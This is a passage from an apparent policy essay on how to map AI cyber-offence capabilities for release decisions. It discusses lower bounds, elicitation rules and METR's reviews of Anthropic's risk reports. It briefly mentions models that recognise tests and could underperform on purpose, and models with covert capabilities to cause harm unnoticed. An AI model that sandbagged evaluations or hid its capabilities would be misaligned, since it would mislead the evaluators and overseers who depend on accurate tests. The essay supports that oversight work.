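| One score, all networks | 39.5% | Restrict |
| One score, hardened networks | 6.5% | Release |
| Table of average results | At most 12% | Release |
| Ability profile | Level 3.5, when hardened networks are level 5 | Release |
| Curve against budget | 12% and rising | Test a larger budget first |
| Conditional quantile | 35% | Restrict |
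| Lower bound | At least 28%, with four conditions untested | Restrict |

Every row comes from the same model. The presentations that favour release all average over the set-ups, which suits forecasts of typical use. For a threshold about misuse, the lower bound is the best starting point because it shows what the testers know and the limits of that knowledge. The table of conditions is a useful addition because it shows which safeguards might work, and it should include results for the best set-ups as well as the averages.

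A lower bound can't justify a release by itself, however low it is. A failure also shouldn't count as evidence about a skill the test didn't reach. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete an industrial range, AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

Some organisations still need a single number. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes choosing a success rate in advance, for example 10%, and reporting the difficulty at which the model's success falls below it. Irregular acknowledges that this loses information. Its FrontierCyber results show how much the reported level can depend on the chosen rate. At 10%, Sol and Astra get the same level, because both have success rates above 10% on Hard challenges and zero on Elite ones. At 25%,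 Astra still reaches Hard, while Sol doesn't even reach Easy.

### Rules on elicitation

Regulators and developers have already written elicitation into their rules. The main European example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, using techniques such as changing the computing budget, scaffold and tools, or fine-tuning the model. Their elicitation must be at least as good as what likely misusers could manage, and it must match how they expect customers to use the model. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case their tests missed something.

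Those two standards can require different tests of the same model. Matching a capable attacker means testing Astra with safeguards off and a good scaffold, while matching ordinary use means testing it with safeguards on, so one score can't represent both. But the Code doesn't prescribe a particular grid of conditions, so a signatory could comply by testing a few well-chosen set-ups.

Developers' own frameworks have similar rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would try to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model by using the most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for testing models without the training that makes them refuse, and for considering the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have the resources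 to use. Both companies have since revised their policies. METR's *Notes* summarise a reference for company staff that covers the Code and laws in California, New York and Illinois.

These rules make it less likely that a test misses a capability because the testers didn't try hard enough. They don't quantify how much effort is enough, and a regulator who receives a low score still needs the record of the search to judge whether the developer complied.

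### A decision that rests on limited capability

OpenAI's rating required evidence that Astra could do something. Some decisions instead require evidence that a model can't do something, and those are much harder to support.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities could be stronger than it believes and that they could change suddenly as models grow.

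In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

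A safety argument of this kind stops holding when the models improve. For an overseer who relies on it, the most useful part of a map is the area around the boundary, because it shows how large a change in tools or budget would invalidate the argument.

The testing environment can also affect where the boundary seems to be. METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the environment looks fake. A model that recognises a capability test could, in principle, underperform on purpose.

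METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The same kind of error is more serious in mapping, where it means recording an untested condition as a failure.

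By November METR had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Careful readers who agree about the danger can thus still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, especially when it was meant to be crossed well before the danger arrived.

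### Too many combinations?

The most practical objection to mapping is its size. A developer with three weeks before a release can't test every combination of settings.

A company doesn't need to test every combination of conditions, because most couldn't change the decision. For the Critical threshold, one set of runs with live defenders would be more useful than testing another ten scaffolds on an undefended network. The conditions in the threshold's definition are good ones to vary first, followed by those the planned safeguards depend on. For example, a company that intends to rely on spending limits should test several budgets.

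Testers can also search for the boundary instead of filling in the whole grid. The US Department of Energy describes two ways to do this in Stormbreaker, a system for testing AI on the protection of critical infrastructure. One changes chosen components, such as the prompt or the tools, in a controlled experiment. The other makes a scenario harder until the model fails. If success always fell as difficulty rose, testers could find the boundary among 64 levels by testing six, halving the range each time. In Irregular's results, however, Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so a search that stopped at the first poor result could have stopped too soon.

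The remaining objection is that the untested combination may be the important one. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. A ranking from the first round would have been out of date as soon as someone wrote that harness. This is a reason to list untested conditions prominently, and the problem is at least as serious for a single score.

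### Maps go out of date

Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. A detailed map of Sol's performance would not have helped much in predicting Astra's.

The parts of a map go out of date at different speeds, though. A recorded success stays true of the model that achieved it, but later tests may overturn a recorded failure. Testers who date their entries can concentrate on repeating the failures, which is cheaper than starting again. Running an existing test on a new model can also be cheap: at the median cost per run, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy came to about $2,000. Building harder tests accounts for most of the expense, and testers who report a single score need those tests too.

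Other companies' models can also make a map out of date. In tests during 2025, AISI found that models with published parameters were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and that gap has since narrowed. As the gap shrinks, restricting who can use a hosted model delays the spread of its capabilities by less. An overseer who knows which capabilities depend on expensive set-ups can at least estimate which will spread last.

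### Could a map help the wrong people?

A complete record of how to get the best performance from a dangerous model would also help people misuse it, so different readers should get different amounts of detail. A government evaluator may need the prompts, the scaffold and every transcript. The public needs only the type of target, whether anyone was defending it, the budget and the level of human help. Irregular left out the technical details of the flaws Astra found because some of those flaws may still be present in software people use.

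Even a coarse map is of some use to an attacker, who learns from AISI's report that one kind of success typically costs $168. Defenders learn this too, and it is more useful to them because they must decide what to fix first. After the report appeared, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

When developers withhold details, outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR's November review partly addressed this problem. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. Developers could treat the withheld parts of a map the same way. They could name the conditions they tested, keep the exact steps private, and let an independent reviewer confirm that the published summary matches those steps.

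### Thresholds need a yes or no

A company has to either release a model or not, and a regulator can't enforce a limit stated as a curve. Someone who has to decide soon may reasonably prefer one number to a page of tables.

A rule can turn measurements that aren't yes-or-no into a yes-or-no decision, and the rule can include conditions. Irregular describes a rule that gives each threat several sets of minimum requirements, and a model poses the risk if it meets any one set. OpenAI's definition already has this structure, with its two criteria, but it lacks numbers. Without a required success rate, people who accept every result can still disagree about whether solving 39% of Hard challenges and no Elite ones counts as being able to attack hardened systems.

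The rule also has to cover missing evidence. OpenAI's August announcement in effect used three answers ("yes", "no" and "cannot rule out") and treated the last as a reason for precautions. That is a sensible default when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it would be too broad as a permanent policy, because testers could almost never give a firm "no" and nearly every new model would be restricted. The rule therefore has to specify which failed searches are enough to count as a "no".

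For Model E, the developer could restrict access if any set-up succeeds in at least 25% of fresh attempts on a hardened network for $100 or less, with no defenders present. It could treat the capability as absent for now if ten set-ups, including one with fine-tuning, all stay below 5% at $1,000. If neither condition is met, it could keep the precautions in place while it tests further. Model E is over the first limit, at 36%. A model that reached 15% would fall between the two limits, and the developer would know which tests to run next.
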